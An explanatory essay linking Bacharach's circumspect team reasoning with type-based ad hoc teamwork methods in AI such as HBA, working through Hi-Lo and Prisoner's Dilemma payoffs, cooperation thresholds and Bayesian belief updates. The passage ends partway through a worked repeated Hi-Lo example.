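# Circumspect team reasoning and type-based ad hoc teamwork: acting for a team when the partner may not

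## Coordinating with a partner one does not know

Team reasoning is a theory of how people choose when they ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?". A team reasoner looks for the combination of actions that would be best for the group and does her part in it. According to Gold's *Team Reasoning*, the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed the idea because orthodox game theory could neither explain nor recommend some very simple acts of cooperation. Bacharach also developed a cautious version, circumspect team reasoning, for someone who thinks the others probably, but not certainly, reason the same way.

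Ad hoc teamwork is the problem in artificial intelligence of building an agent that cooperates well with partners it has never met, without any prior arrangement. A common approach gives the agent a list of ways a partner might behave, a degree of belief in each, and a rule for revising those beliefs as the partner acts. The agent then chooses the action that works best given its current beliefs about the partner.

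The literatures on team reasoning and type-based ad hoc teamwork developed separately, but both concern cooperation with a partner whose way of choosing is uncertain. A team reasoner starts from what would be best for everyone, whereas an agent using type-based ad hoc teamwork starts from what its partner will probably do. A small game shows why this difference matters.

### The Hi-Lo game

Two players each choose Hi or Lo at the same time, without talking. Each gets 2 if both choose Hi, 1 if both choose Lo, and nothing if they choose differently.

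| | Player 2 chooses Hi | Player 2 chooses Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Hi** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Lo** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, repeat a story that fits these numbers. Two children are trapped in one room of a burning building and a third child in another. Two neighbours have broken in at different points. Each has time to reach only one room, and a rescue works only if both go to the same one. Everyone can see that both should go to the room with two children. In experiments with the abstract game, virtually everyone also picks Hi.

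Game theory does not deliver that answer as easily as it should. Its basic principle is the best response, which means choosing whatever gives the highest expected payoff, given what you believe the other player will do. Let p be the probability that Player 1 assigns to Player 2 choosing Hi. Then Hi gives Player 1 an expected payoff of 2p, and Lo gives 1 − p, so Hi is better if p is above one third and Lo is better if p is below it. But the best-response principle does not provide a value for p.

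In the standard theory, it could come only from the assumption that both players are rational, meaning that they best respond to their beliefs, and that this is common knowledge: each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Player 1 can therefore reason that Player 2 will choose Hi if Player 2 thinks Player 1 is sufficiently likely to choose Hi. But whether Player 2 thinks so depends on what Player 2 thinks Player 1 expects Player 2 to do, and continuing this reasoning never establishes which option either player will choose.

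No valid argument from the theory's assumptions can break the circle and show that rational players choose Hi, because those assumptions can all hold when both players choose Lo. Suppose that each player confidently expects the other to choose Lo. Each then does best by choosing Lo, so both expectations come true. Both players are perfectly rational, and each knows that the other is.

(Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo) are both Nash equilibria, because each player's choice is a best response to the other's. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, note a third equilibrium, in which each player chooses Hi at random with probability one third. The theory rules out none of the three, even though the third gives each player an average payoff of only two thirds, which is less than each would get from (Lo, Lo).

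Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, review the main repairs. One appeals to the fact that (Hi, Hi) stands out. But this gives Player 1 no reason to choose Hi unless Player 1 expects Player 2 to act on it, and Player 2 is in the same position. Another is to have Player 1, who knows nothing about Player 2, treat Player 2's two choices as equally likely. Hi then earns 1 on average and Lo earns one half, so Player 1 should choose Hi. But Player 2 could follow the same argument, foresee that Player 1 will choose Hi, and so choose Hi for certain, which contradicts Player 1's initial belief.

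A third repair adds the missing step as an axiom: rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for all of them, if there is one. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed this in 1988 but admitted that it was a stopgap. Harsanyi later gave it up, persuaded by Robert Aumann's argument that even an agreement to play the best equilibrium need not hold. Aumann's example was the Stag Hunt, a related game in which a player wants her partner to cooperate whatever she intends to do herself, so her promises carry no information. His objection has little force in Hi-Lo, because a player who intends Lo has no wish to make her partner expect Hi. Harsanyi and Selten raised a more damaging objection themselves, that the axiom does not explain why the best equilibrium is the rational one.

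### Reasoning as a team

Team reasoning changes the question the players ask. *What Is Team Reasoning?*, a set of lecture slides, quotes Bacharach's definition: a team reasoner works out "the best possible feasible combination of actions" for all the team's members, and then does her part in it. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, turn this into an explicit pattern of inference. In slightly simplified wording, a member of a group reasons as follows:

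1. I belong to this group.
2. It is common knowledge among us that every member identifies with the group.
3. It is common knowledge among us that every member wants the team payoff, U, to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge among us that one particular combination of actions, and no other, makes U as high as possible.
5. Therefore I should do my part in that combination.

To identify with a group, in this sense, is to think of it as a single agent with a single objective. That agent ranks outcomes by the team payoff U. In Hi-Lo the players' interests coincide exactly, so U can be the payoff they share, which is 2 for (Hi, Hi), 1 for (Lo, Lo) and 0 for the rest. (Hi, Hi) ranks highest, so each player concludes that she should choose Hi, and she does not need to estimate p. Because team reasoning compares whole combinations of actions, its recommendation is not conditional on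 what the other player does, as a best response is.

Like Harsanyi and Selten's axiom, team reasoning gets the right answer by assuming something extra. Gold and Colman think it is better than the axiom because it leaves the ordinary idea of rationality unchanged. An agent still takes the best available means to its ends. The theory adds that the agent can be a group, which makes individual choice the special case of a group with one member. That seems right as far as it goes, but the argument then depends heavily on its second premise. It shows that choosing Hi is rational *given* that the players identify with the pair and know this of each other.

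The theory's supporters disagree about whether partners ought to identify with the pair. For Bacharach, identification is a psychological event. The situation strikes a person as a problem "for us" or "for me", much as an ambiguous drawing looks like a duck or a rabbit, and she does not choose between the two. Sugden allows a choice, but not one that instrumental rationality can assess. The philosopher Susan Hurley held that a theory of rational choice should specify which unit of agency to adopt. Gold and Colman explain that this is difficult because comparing the units requires a standard, and it is hard to say whose goals would set that standard before we have settled who the agent is.

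The fourth premise carries a restriction as well. If two combinations tie for best, the schema gives no advice.

### Why sharing a payoff is not enough

One might suspect that talk of group agency just means that the players care about each other. If so, one could keep ordinary game theory, include that concern in the payoffs and let each player choose alone.

This fails in Hi-Lo. If each player gives some weight to her own payoff and the rest to her partner's, the table stays the same, because the two payoffs in every cell are equal and so is any weighted average of them. Two complete egoists therefore face the same table as two complete altruists, with the same two equilibria and the same missing p. Gold and Sugden point out that a dislike of inequality changes nothing either, because every outcome gives both players the same payoff.

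They make the same point with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where changing the payoffs does at least do something. In their version each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator 0. A self-interested player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Now give both players the team's payoff, taken as the average of the two individual payoffs:

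| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

When each player wants only what is best for the pair, neither is tempted to exploit the other. The game becomes a variant of Hi-Lo, with mutual cooperation in place of Hi and mutual defection in place of Lo. Both players can still defect if each expects the other to. Cooperating is the better choice for a player only if she puts the chance of her partner cooperating above one quarter. To reach mutual cooperation without relying on such an estimate, the players have to change who is choosing as well as what they want. Gold and Sugden call the change in who is choosing a transformation of agency, as opposed to a transformation of payoffs.

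Designers of artificial agents have run into the same difficulty. In fully cooperative reinforcement learning, all the agents receive a common reward, so each agent's payoff is already the team's payoff. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained agents on a game with ten levers. Two players who pull the same lever earn 1 point if it is one of nine ordinary levers and 0.9 if it is the tenth. Players who pull different levers earn nothing. The agents learned by self-play, in which each agent trains with copies of itself. Each pair settled on one of the nine ordinary levers and scored 1. When the researchers paired agents from separate training runs, they failed entirely to coordinate, because each run had settled on its lever arbitrarily.

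### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Failures like this one partly motivate research on unfamiliar partners. In 2010, Peter Stone and colleagues posed ad hoc teamwork as a formal challenge, which is to create an agent that collaborates efficiently and robustly with unknown teammates on tasks to which all of them can contribute. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) identifies three assumptions in the work that followed. First, the teammates have had no chance to settle roles or train together. Second, the designer controls one agent, which cannot alter its teammates' policies or any ability they have to learn. Third, all the teammates share an objective, though some may have further goals that do not conflict with it. The standard example is a pick-up football match among strangers. Research on the problem now includes language models. *The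 Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests whether they can work together in ordinary language without a protocol agreed in advance.

Researchers often conflate zero-shot coordination with ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky and colleagues class it as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards. *CooT* (2025) instead characterizes it as coordination in which the agent does not adapt during the interaction. Hu and colleagues originally posed a more distinctive problem, in which several designers each build an agent separately, and asked what learning rule those designers should all agree to use. Each agent's partner is therefore a product of the same rule. Later work has loosened this condition, as *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) observes, and now also tests agents with humans and with partners trained by other methods, which brings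 it closer to ad hoc teamwork.

The original distinction is worth keeping because the two problems can have different answers. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues show this with the levers in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021). An ad hoc agent gives a best response to a population of teammates. If those teammates are self-play agents spread evenly over the nine ordinary levers, the agent should pull one of the nine and will match its partner about one time in nine. Designers choosing a rule for everybody should have their agents pull the 0.9 lever, the only one that separately built agents can single out without shared labels. Either choice earns nothing in the other situation, because the partners then pull different levers.

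Zero-shot coordination in this original sense is much like simple team reasoning, since both involve finding a plan that covers every side and relying on every side to follow it. Hu and colleagues proposed a training method, other-play, that favours strategies which still work when the partner breaks ties differently. Treutlein and colleagues proved that this method can fail when several incompatible strategies score equally well on that test. The fourth premise of the team-reasoning schema leaves the same gap.

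### Types and Bayesian games

Type-based methods take their name from an idea in Harsanyi's (1967) *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, which considers players who do not know each other's payoffs. For example, two firms may compete on price when neither knows the other's costs. The first firm's decision then depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end.

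Harsanyi solved this by treating each firm as if chance had picked it from a population of possible firms. Each possible firm is a type, with its own costs, financial resources and knowledge about its rival. A firm knows its own type but not its rival's, and both know the probabilities with which types are drawn. One probability distribution then replaces the endless layers of beliefs, and each firm can maximise its expected payoff given its own type. Such a game is called a Bayesian game.

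Modelling the situation as a Bayesian game makes uncertainty about who the other player is manageable, but it does not settle what two players will do once they know everything about each other. Hi-Lo is a trivial Bayesian game, with one type for each player, and it still has several equilibria. Harsanyi explicitly left open what should count as the solution of a game once it has been set up.

In ad hoc teamwork, a "type" is a complete rule for how the partner might behave, giving the probability of each possible next action based on the history so far. Harsanyi's types still have to decide what to do, but these types already specify how the partner acts. An agent with beliefs over them can therefore calculate p. In Hi-Lo, suppose the agent thinks there is a 1/4 chance that its partner always chooses Hi and a 3/4 chance that its partner always chooses Lo. Hi then has an expected payoff of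 0.5 and Lo has 0.75, so the agent should choose Lo. Player 1's circular reasoning does not arise, because the hypothesised partner follows a given rule and does not try to work out what the agent will do. Algorithms such as HBA and PLASTIC apply the same principle to much longer interactions.

A real partner may well be doing exactly that, perhaps as a member of a team. Simple team reasoning has the reverse weakness, because it needs common knowledge that everyone identifies with the group. Gold and Sugden regard that as unrealistic in some situations. They report that typically between 40 and 50 per cent of people cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas played anonymously for money, so a player who sees the game as a problem "for us" can hardly assume that her partner does too. Sugden holds that she should wait until she has some assurance about the others. Bacharach holds that she may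 go ahead without it, provided that her plan allows for the probability, which he writes ω, that any given player is reasoning as part of the team. A designer who builds a machine to reason as a team member faces the same problem, because the designer can decide how the machine reasons but not how its partner does.

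## The circumspect schema and its arithmetic

Before Bacharach, moral philosophers had asked how to cooperate when some people may not join in. Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) began from two demands that utilitarians make of a moral theory: a person who follows it should bring about the best results she can in her circumstances, and any group of people who follow it should bring about the best results the group can.

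In a game with the structure of Hi-Lo, agents can meet one of the two demands without meeting the other. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, can each push a button or leave it alone. *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a short online exposition of Regan, describes a version in which the best result comes if both push, the result is worth 6 if neither pushes, and it is worth nothing if only one pushes. If neither pushes, each has done the best thing possible given what the other did, so both have obeyed act-utilitarianism, but together they have missed the best result. Regan proved that no theory which assesses only the acts people choose, and ignores how they arrive at them, can guarantee that every group following it will achieve the best result it can.

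Under Regan's alternative, part of what people ought to do is decide in a certain way. Each person is ready to cooperate and finds out who else is willing and able to, and how the rest are disposed to behave. She then looks for the best plan for those who are willing, given how the rest will behave, and does her part in it. If nobody else is willing, the plan covers only her, which Regan calls "co-operating with the empty class". So if Poof is not going to push, Whiff should not push either.

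The difficult step is working out who is willing. Someone who wrongly assumes that a person is willing will make a plan which that person may not follow. Two willing people who wrongly assume each other unwilling may both leave the button alone. Identifying cooperators also threatens a regress, because being a cooperator includes recognising the other cooperators, who must recognise you in turn. Regan answers this with a procedure that takes a finite number of steps, in which each cooperator needs to know only that the others will act on whatever plan they conclude is best. But he guarantees the best results only for people who have identified each other correctly, which does not help someone whose partner is willing with probability 0.6.

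### From known outsiders to possible ones

Gold and Sugden formalise Regan's advice as restricted team reasoning, a name they take from Bacharach. Let S be the whole group and T the members of S who identify with it. The members of T know who belongs to T. They look for the combination of their own actions that maximises U, given what the rest of S does, and each does her part. In Regan's theory, S is everybody and U measures the good of everybody, so the cooperators also work for the good of people who do not cooperate.

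Suppose four neighbours need to clear snow from a road they share, and everyone knows that one of them never helps. The other three should find the best way to divide the road among themselves. The problem is harder if any of the four might stay at home and nobody knows who will. They then need a plan that gives all four a task but still works reasonably well when some do not appear. This plan can be quite different from the best plan for a reliable team. For example, it might send two people to the stretch that an ambulance would need, although one would be enough if she were certain to come.

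Bacharach (2006), in *Beyond Individual Choice*, a book that Gold and Sugden edited after his death, deals with this harder case through circumspect team reasoning. Gold and Sugden's version supposes that a random process decides, separately for each member of S, whether she belongs to T. Each belongs with probability ω, which is greater than zero. A protocol, P, assigns an action to every member of S, but only those who turn out to belong to T will follow it. In outline, a member of T reasons:

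1. I belong to T.
2. Everyone in T identifies with S.
3. Everyone in T wants U to be as high as possible.
4. Given what people outside T do, P makes U as high as possible, and no other protocol does.
5. Therefore I should do my part in P.

Since nobody knows in advance who belongs to T, "as high as possible" here means the highest expected value.

Premises 2 to 4 must each be T-conditional common knowledge, meaning common knowledge among whoever the members happen to be. Gold and Sugden illustrate this with an underground organisation divided into cells. A recruit meets only a few of her comrades, but she has sworn an oath, and her recruiters have told her that every member swears the same one. She therefore knows that the other members know the oath, even though she does not know who they are.

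In the second premise, the members of T identify with S, the whole group, rather than with T. Gold and Sugden explain that Bacharach's psychology rules out identifying with T, because identification is a person's response to her situation and T is the set of people who have responded that way. If they had to identify with T, the team would have to exist before anyone could join it. Because members identify with S, U also counts what happens to people outside T.

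When ω is 1, the circumspect schema becomes the simple one. Restricted team reasoning is the other extreme, in which it is already certain whether each person is a member. Gold (2014) reports in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* that Bacharach preferred the circumspect form because it is more general. We often do not know whether other people identify with the group, or what they will do if they don't.

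### The threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, the individual payoffs are 10, 8, 6 and 0, and the team payoff U is the average of the two players' payoffs. U is therefore 8 if both players cooperate (uC), 5 if only one does (uF) and 6 if neither does (uD). An outsider reasons for herself and defects.

Now consider the protocol under which both players should cooperate. With probability ω² both are team reasoners and both cooperate. With probability 2ω(1 − ω) exactly one is, so one cooperates and the other defects. With probability (1 − ω)² neither is, and both defect. The protocol is therefore worth

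ω²uC + 2ω(1 − ω)uF + (1 − ω)²uD

which with these numbers comes to 6 − 2ω + 4ω². Telling both players to defect is worth 6 for certain. Joint cooperation is better when 4ω² is greater than 2ω, which means when ω is above one half. Telling just one of them to cooperate is worth 6 − ω, which is never the best plan.

Cooperation does harm when ω is low. The cooperative protocol is worth 5.75 when ω is one quarter, because a cooperator will usually meet a defector, and 6.75 when ω is three quarters.

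Gold and Sugden give a general formula for the threshold. If G is what the team gains when both cooperate instead of neither (uC − uD), and L is what it loses when only one cooperates instead of neither (uD − uF), their formula amounts to

ω* = 2L / (G + 2L)

Here G is 2 and L is 1, which again gives one half. L counts twice because either player might end up cooperating alone.

If uF is at least as high as uD, the threshold disappears. A lone cooperator then does the team no harm, so joint cooperation is the best protocol at every positive ω. This happens in ordinary games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 that Karpus and Gold use. Averaging the two players' payoffs gives the team 2 when both cooperate, 1.5 when one does and 1 when neither does. A circumspect team reasoner should cooperate in that game even if she thinks her partner will almost certainly defect.

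Bacharach used this model to explain why both choices are common in one-shot experiments. Players who see the game as a problem "for us" cooperate, and the others defect. On this explanation, the share of players who cooperate is ω. But in the game with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, team reasoners who know ω should all defect if it is below one half, so the model allows only a cooperation rate of zero or of at least 50 per cent. The usual rate across experiments is 40 to 50 per cent, a range that the model mostly rules out for this game. That figure comes from games with many different payoffs, so it does not refute the model, but it does mean that the explanation works much better for games like Karpus and Gold's than for this one, which Gold and Sugden use as their numerical example.

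### Hi-Lo and what outsiders do

The fourth premise requires the members of T to know how outsiders act. This is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because outsiders have a dominant choice. They have none in Hi-Lo, so the members still lack the probability p that Player 1 lacked, though they now need it only for outsiders.

Gold and Sugden apply the circumspect schema only to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Hi-Lo results below follow from their schema, but Gold and Sugden do not state them.

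In the game with payoffs of 2 and 1, suppose first that outsiders always choose Lo. Under the protocol of choosing Hi, the pair gets 2 when both players are team reasoners, nothing when only one is, and 1 when neither is. The expected payoff is 2ω² + (1 − ω)², or 1 − 2ω + 3ω². The protocol of choosing Lo yields 1 for certain, so Hi is better only when ω is above two thirds. A team reasoner who puts ω at 0.6 should therefore choose Lo, even though nearly everyone finds Hi the obvious choice in this game.

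Now suppose that outsiders choose Hi with probability 1/3, as in the third equilibrium of the game. Against such a partner, Hi earns 2 × 1/3 and Lo earns 1 × 2/3, so both earn 2/3. Two outsiders who meet also average 2/3. The choice of protocol therefore matters only when both players are team reasoners, in which case Hi gives 2 and Lo gives 1. The Hi protocol is worth 2/3 + (4/3)ω² and the Lo protocol 2/3 + (1/3)ω², so Hi is better at every positive ω.

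The threshold falls steadily between these two cases. If an outsider chooses Hi with probability h, and h is below one third, the threshold is (2 − 6h)/(3 − 6h).

| Chance that an outsider chooses Hi | Hi is the best protocol when |
|---|---|
| 0 | ω is above 2/3 |
| 1/6 | ω is above 1/2 |
| 1/4 | ω is above 1/3 |
| 1/3 or more | ω is above 0 |

The right choice therefore depends on what outsiders do as well as on ω. A team reasoner who is sure that ω is one half should choose Lo if outsiders never choose Hi, and Hi if they choose it a quarter of the time. Bacharach liked the circumspect form partly because we often do not know what outsiders will do, but the schema still requires all the team reasoners to share a belief about it.

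In ordinary Hi-Lo games, players probably form the belief easily. Gold and Sugden report an experiment in which Nicholas Bardsley gave 56 Dutch students two such games. The ratio of Hi's payoff to Lo's was 10 to 1 in the first and 10 to 9 in the second. In each game, 54 students chose Hi. If outsiders always chose Lo, the threshold for ω would be about 0.18 in the first game and 0.95 in the second. If students had expected that, some might have switched to Lo in the second game, so it seems more likely that hardly anyone expected a partner to choose Lo.

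Outsiders matter more in a game that Karpus and Gold describe from a later experiment by Bardsley and colleagues. Each player picks one of four options. If they match, each gets 10 for any of the first three options and 9 for the fourth. Nothing distinguishes the three 10s. The game has the same structure as the lever game, and the experimenters expected team reasoners to choose the 9, since two people who each pick a 10 will match only a third of the time. They compared this with a theory in which individual reasoners never choose the 9, because they respond to a partner who picks at random, or to someone who responds in that way, and so on.

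If those are the outsiders, a circumspect team reasoner should choose the 9 only if ω is above 20/37, or about 0.54. Choosing a 10 is worth 10/3 on average whoever the partner is, while choosing the 9 is worth 9ω² + (10/3)(1 − ω)². Players in Amsterdam mostly behaved as the experimenters expected of team reasoners, and players in Nottingham did not. The experimenters suspected that other tasks in the same session had influenced how people reasoned. A circumspect team reasoner who expected few others to reason as a team would also have avoided the 9, so the Nottingham choices are weaker evidence against team reasoning than they seem.

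### What ω measures

Bacharach treats identification as a psychological event, so he takes ω to be the probability that a situation will strike someone as a problem "for us". On his account, ω rises when players can see that individual reasoning might leave them all worse off than they could be by acting together. It falls when a player notices that her partner could double-cross her by defecting in the expectation that she will cooperate. Both possibilities exist in the Prisoner's Dilemma but only the first exists in Hi-Lo, so ω should be higher in Hi-Lo.

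Seeing the problem as "ours" and reasoning as a team could in principle be separate steps, and Gold quotes a footnote in which Bacharach allows for this. If a person identifies with the group with probability v, and someone who identifies team reasons with probability p (unrelated to the earlier p), then the probability that the person team reasons is ω = pv. Elsewhere, Bacharach assumed that the second step always follows the first.

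Bacharach had no way to calculate ω from the game. Smerilli (2010), in *We-thinking and vacillation between frames*, quotes him calling this "an important lacuna" in his theory. One proposal ties ω to how closely the players' payoffs rise and fall together. Smerilli objects that this measure can be the same for a Prisoner's Dilemma and for a game in which individual and team reasoning agree. In her own model, a player switches between the two frames. The "we" frame becomes more likely the more the pair would gain by leaving the individual solution, and less likely the more each player would gain by abandoning the joint one.

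Smerilli sets unreliable partners aside, but her formula can supply an ω for the circumspect calculation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, moving from joint defection to joint cooperation raises the pair's average payoff by 2, and each player gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator. If the two individual temptations are added, as in her worked example, the probability of the "we" frame is 2/(2 + 4), or one third. That is below the threshold of one half, so the team reasoners should defect. If the temptations are averaged, the probability is exactly one half. The model doesn't specify how to combine them, so we cannot yet tell whether a circumspect team would cooperate in this game.

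### Independence and common knowledge

Gold and Sugden assume that one player's frame has no bearing on the other's. Bacharach's own ideas give reasons to doubt this. In notes that Gold and Sugden quote, he imagines one person seeing the possibility of acting together and making a suggestion, such as "Would you like to dance?", which can put the other person in the same frame. Two players may also share a background that neither knows about.

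Correlation of this kind makes cooperation easier to justify, because a cooperator is less likely to be alone than if the two players' membership of T were independent. Let r be the correlation between their memberships. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold for ω becomes (1 − 2r)/(2 − 2r). It is one half with no correlation and one third with a correlation of one quarter. Once the correlation reaches one half, cooperation is the best protocol at every positive ω.

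Independence is a simplifying assumption that Bacharach's approach does not need. In an earlier paper, Bacharach (1999) allowed for several teams and assigned probabilities to which team an agent reasons for. According to Smerilli, each agent in that model receives a signal before choosing, and the agents know the joint distribution of signals and participation. This allows for correlation, but agents must know much more than a single number.

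Common knowledge of ω is harder to defend. Bacharach's reason for assuming it, as Gold reports, is that someone who comes to see a problem as "ours" also gets some sense of how likely others are to see it that way. That is plausible, but having some sense of the likelihood doesn't mean that every team reasoner knows its exact value and knows that the others know it. Suppose two team reasoners play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and one puts ω at 0.6 and the other at 0.4. If each follows the protocol that her own estimate favours, one cooperates and the other defects. Both are trying to do what is best for the pair, but the team gets 5, the worst result available.

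The schema's fourth premise requires the members to know which protocol is best, and for that they need only know whether ω is above or below the threshold. If it is common knowledge among them that ω is above 0.7, they can disagree about its exact value. The assumption is demanding only when ω is close to the threshold. There the two protocols have nearly the same expected value, though a mismatch between team reasoners still reduces the payoff by as much as ever. The threshold also depends on whether the reasoner takes her own membership as certain. The formula's average includes cases in which she is an outsider, and excluding them lowers the threshold in both games.

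### Should a team reasoner wait for assurance?

A circumspect team reasoner may cooperate and then find that her partner has defected (in the slang of these experiments, she has been "suckered"). Sugden thinks team reasoning should not expose people to this, because he sees its point as mutual advantage. In his view, each member does her part on the understanding that the others will do theirs, and no one should end up worse off for having reasoned as a team member.

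Gold and Sugden set out his alternative as mutually assured team reasoning. It recommends an action only if each member has reason to believe that the others identify with the group, accept its objective, and endorse and act on this same kind of reasoning. The schema looks circular because it refers to itself. Gold and Sugden compare it to a treaty that comes into force once enough countries have ratified it, so that a country can ratify first and be bound only when enough others have followed. The assurance might come from a public promise or from long experience, as when people in a town generally give directions to strangers who ask.

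The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates Sugden's worry. Suppose ω is one half, so joint cooperation and joint defection are equally good for the team, at an average of 6. Under the cooperative protocol, a team reasoner gets 8 half the time and nothing the other half, which averages 4. An outsider gets 10 half the time and 6 the other half, which averages 8. The team reasoner could guarantee herself at least 6 by defecting. Her average from cooperating reaches 6 only when ω reaches three quarters. Between one half and three quarters, the protocol is good for the pair because outsiders gain more from it than team reasoners lose.

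Bacharach could accept all these numbers. His team reasoner identifies with the whole group, outsiders included, and acts for it rather than for her own payoff. Given that aim, her choice is instrumentally rational. He also argued that anyone who concludes that "we" should carry out a combination of actions is logically committed to doing her own part. Gold notes that not everyone accepts this step, but that ordinary decision theory has a similar difficulty explaining why a person should act today for the sake of her life as a whole. Bacharach thought that identifying with a group could also explain why members of nationalist movements are ready to die for the group.

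That example makes Sugden's worry look reasonable, but his remedy leaves a team reasoner without advice in the situations that circumspect reasoning was meant for. If everyone knows that ω is 0.9, nobody has the required assurance, and the players in Hi-Lo must again look for best responses without a value for p. A Hi-Lo player who does have assurance hardly needs a special schema, since choosing Hi is then also her best response. Assurance matters more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who trusts her partner still has a reason to defect.

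Part of the disagreement is about U. Averaging the payoffs counts 10 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator as 5. Karpus and Gold show that if the row player's reward for defecting on a cooperator in their Prisoner's Dilemma rises from 3 to 5, the average is highest when the row player defects and the column player cooperates. Bacharach expected team payoffs to respect fairness and never insisted on the average. If the team payoff is instead the lower of the two players' payoffs, then in the game with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, uF drops from 5 to 0 and the threshold for cooperating rises from one half to six sevenths.

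A team reasoner with that objective would need a good deal of persuading before she risked being exploited, but she would still have a plan for every value of ω. This meets much of Sugden's concern about exploitation without giving up on uncertain partners, though it would not fully satisfy him, because he wants assurance rather than a favourable gamble. The concern does not arise in tasks where the partners share a single reward, such as Hi-Lo, where both get nothing if a team reasoner chooses Hi and her partner chooses Lo.

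## How type-based agents choose: HBA and PLASTIC

Circumspect team reasoning depends on a belief about what outsiders do, but the schema does not specify where that belief comes from or how to revise it. Type-based methods address this problem by having the agent infer from its partner's actions which of the types it is considering fits best.

The most explicit version is Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), which Stefano Albrecht and Subramanian Ramamoorthy introduced in 2013. It combines Harsanyi's types with Richard Bellman's principle that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best choices that can follow it. *Utilising Policy Types for Effective Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Albrecht, 2015) gives the fullest account.

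### The stochastic Bayesian game

Harsanyi's original games had no states and no passage of time, so they could not describe two robots clearing a warehouse together. Albrecht adds both, and calls the result a stochastic Bayesian game. In the warehouse, a state would record where the robots are and which boxes remain. Each step of the game then runs as follows:

1. Chance draws a type for each player, who learns only her own.
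2. Each player chooses an action, with probabilities that depend on her type and on everything that has happened so far.
3. The game moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance, and each player receives a payoff.

This continues until the game reaches a state that ends the task. A type fixes a player's payoffs as well as her behaviour, and since behaviour can depend on the whole history, a single type can describe a player who learns. The model can also draw a new type at random partway through the game to represent a partner who changes her approach.

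Harsanyi's players know the possible types and their probabilities, but in the harder version of Albrecht's problem the agent knows neither. It relies on *hypothesised* types. An expert can supply these or a program can generate them, but they may not include the partner's true type. The agent does know how its own and its partner's actions change the state, and it can see the current state and all past actions.

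HBA only has to find a best response. Albrecht does not look for an equilibrium, because that would mean assuming the partner is rational or also reasons about types. The players don't need to share a payoff either, so HBA applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma as well as to teamwork.

### The belief and the lookahead

With one partner, HBA uses these quantities:

- s is a state, and s′ is a state that may follow it.
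- a is an action by the agent, and b is an action by the partner.
- H is the actual history so far. h is an imagined history, which starts as H and grows as the agent looks ahead. h′ is h with one more step added.
- θ is a hypothesised type, and P(θ) is the agent's prior belief in it, before the partner has done anything.
- π(b | h, θ) is the probability that a partner of type θ chooses b after history h.
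- T(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability that actions a and b lead from s to s′.
- u(s, a, b) is the agent's immediate payoff.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later payoffs less weight.

The agent's belief in a type after history H is

Pr(θ | H) = P(θ) L(H | θ) / Σ P(θ′) L(H | θ′)

where L(H | θ) is the likelihood. To find it, the agent takes the probability that type θ gave to each action the partner actually chose, and multiplies these probabilities together. The sum runs over all the hypothesised types θ′ and makes the beliefs add up to 1.

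Two equations that refer to each other then give the value of an action. Here Σθ, Σb and Σs′ mean adding up over all types, all partner actions and all next states:

E(a, s, h) = Σθ Pr(θ | H) Σb π(b | h, θ) Q(a, b, s, h)

Q(a, b, s, h) = Σs′ T(s′ | s, a, b) [u(s, a, b) + γ max E(a′, s′, h′)]

Q, the value of a particular pair of actions, is the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the agent's best next action, a′. E averages Q over what the partner might do, first within each type and then across types. HBA chooses the action with the highest E. Because Q and E are defined in terms of each other, the calculation would never end in an endless game, so in practice the agent looks only a fixed number of steps ahead or samples some of the possible futures.

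With several partners, HBA usually keeps a separate belief about each one's type and multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the types are independent. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) describes this assumption as prevalent in such work. Gold and Sugden make the same simplification when they treat each person's membership of the team as independent of the others'.

### One decision in repeated Hi-Lo

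Albrecht does not apply HBA to Hi-Lo, but the game with payoffs of 2 and 1 is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose an agent and its partner play five rounds with γ = 1, and the agent considers two types of partner. A *copier* repeats the agent's previous choice. A *creature of habit* chooses Lo with probability 3/4 and Hi with probability 1/4 in every round. A copier has nothing to copy in the first round, so we assume it chooses with the same probabilities as a creature of habit. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to each type.

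In round 1 the agent chooses Hi and the partner chooses Lo. In round 2 both switch. Under both types, the partner's first action had a probability of 3/4. In round 2 a copier was certain to choose Hi, while a creature of habit would do so with a probability of only 1/4. The likelihood of both actions together is therefore 3/4 for the copier and 3/16 for the creature of habit, so the agent now assigns a probability of 0.8 to the copier and 0.2 to the creature of habit.

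Three rounds remain. The agent last chose Lo, so a copier will choose Lo next. The partner will choose Hi only if it is a creature of habit and makes its less frequent choice. The probability of this is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. For the next round alone, Hi is worth 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 and Lo is worth 0.95.

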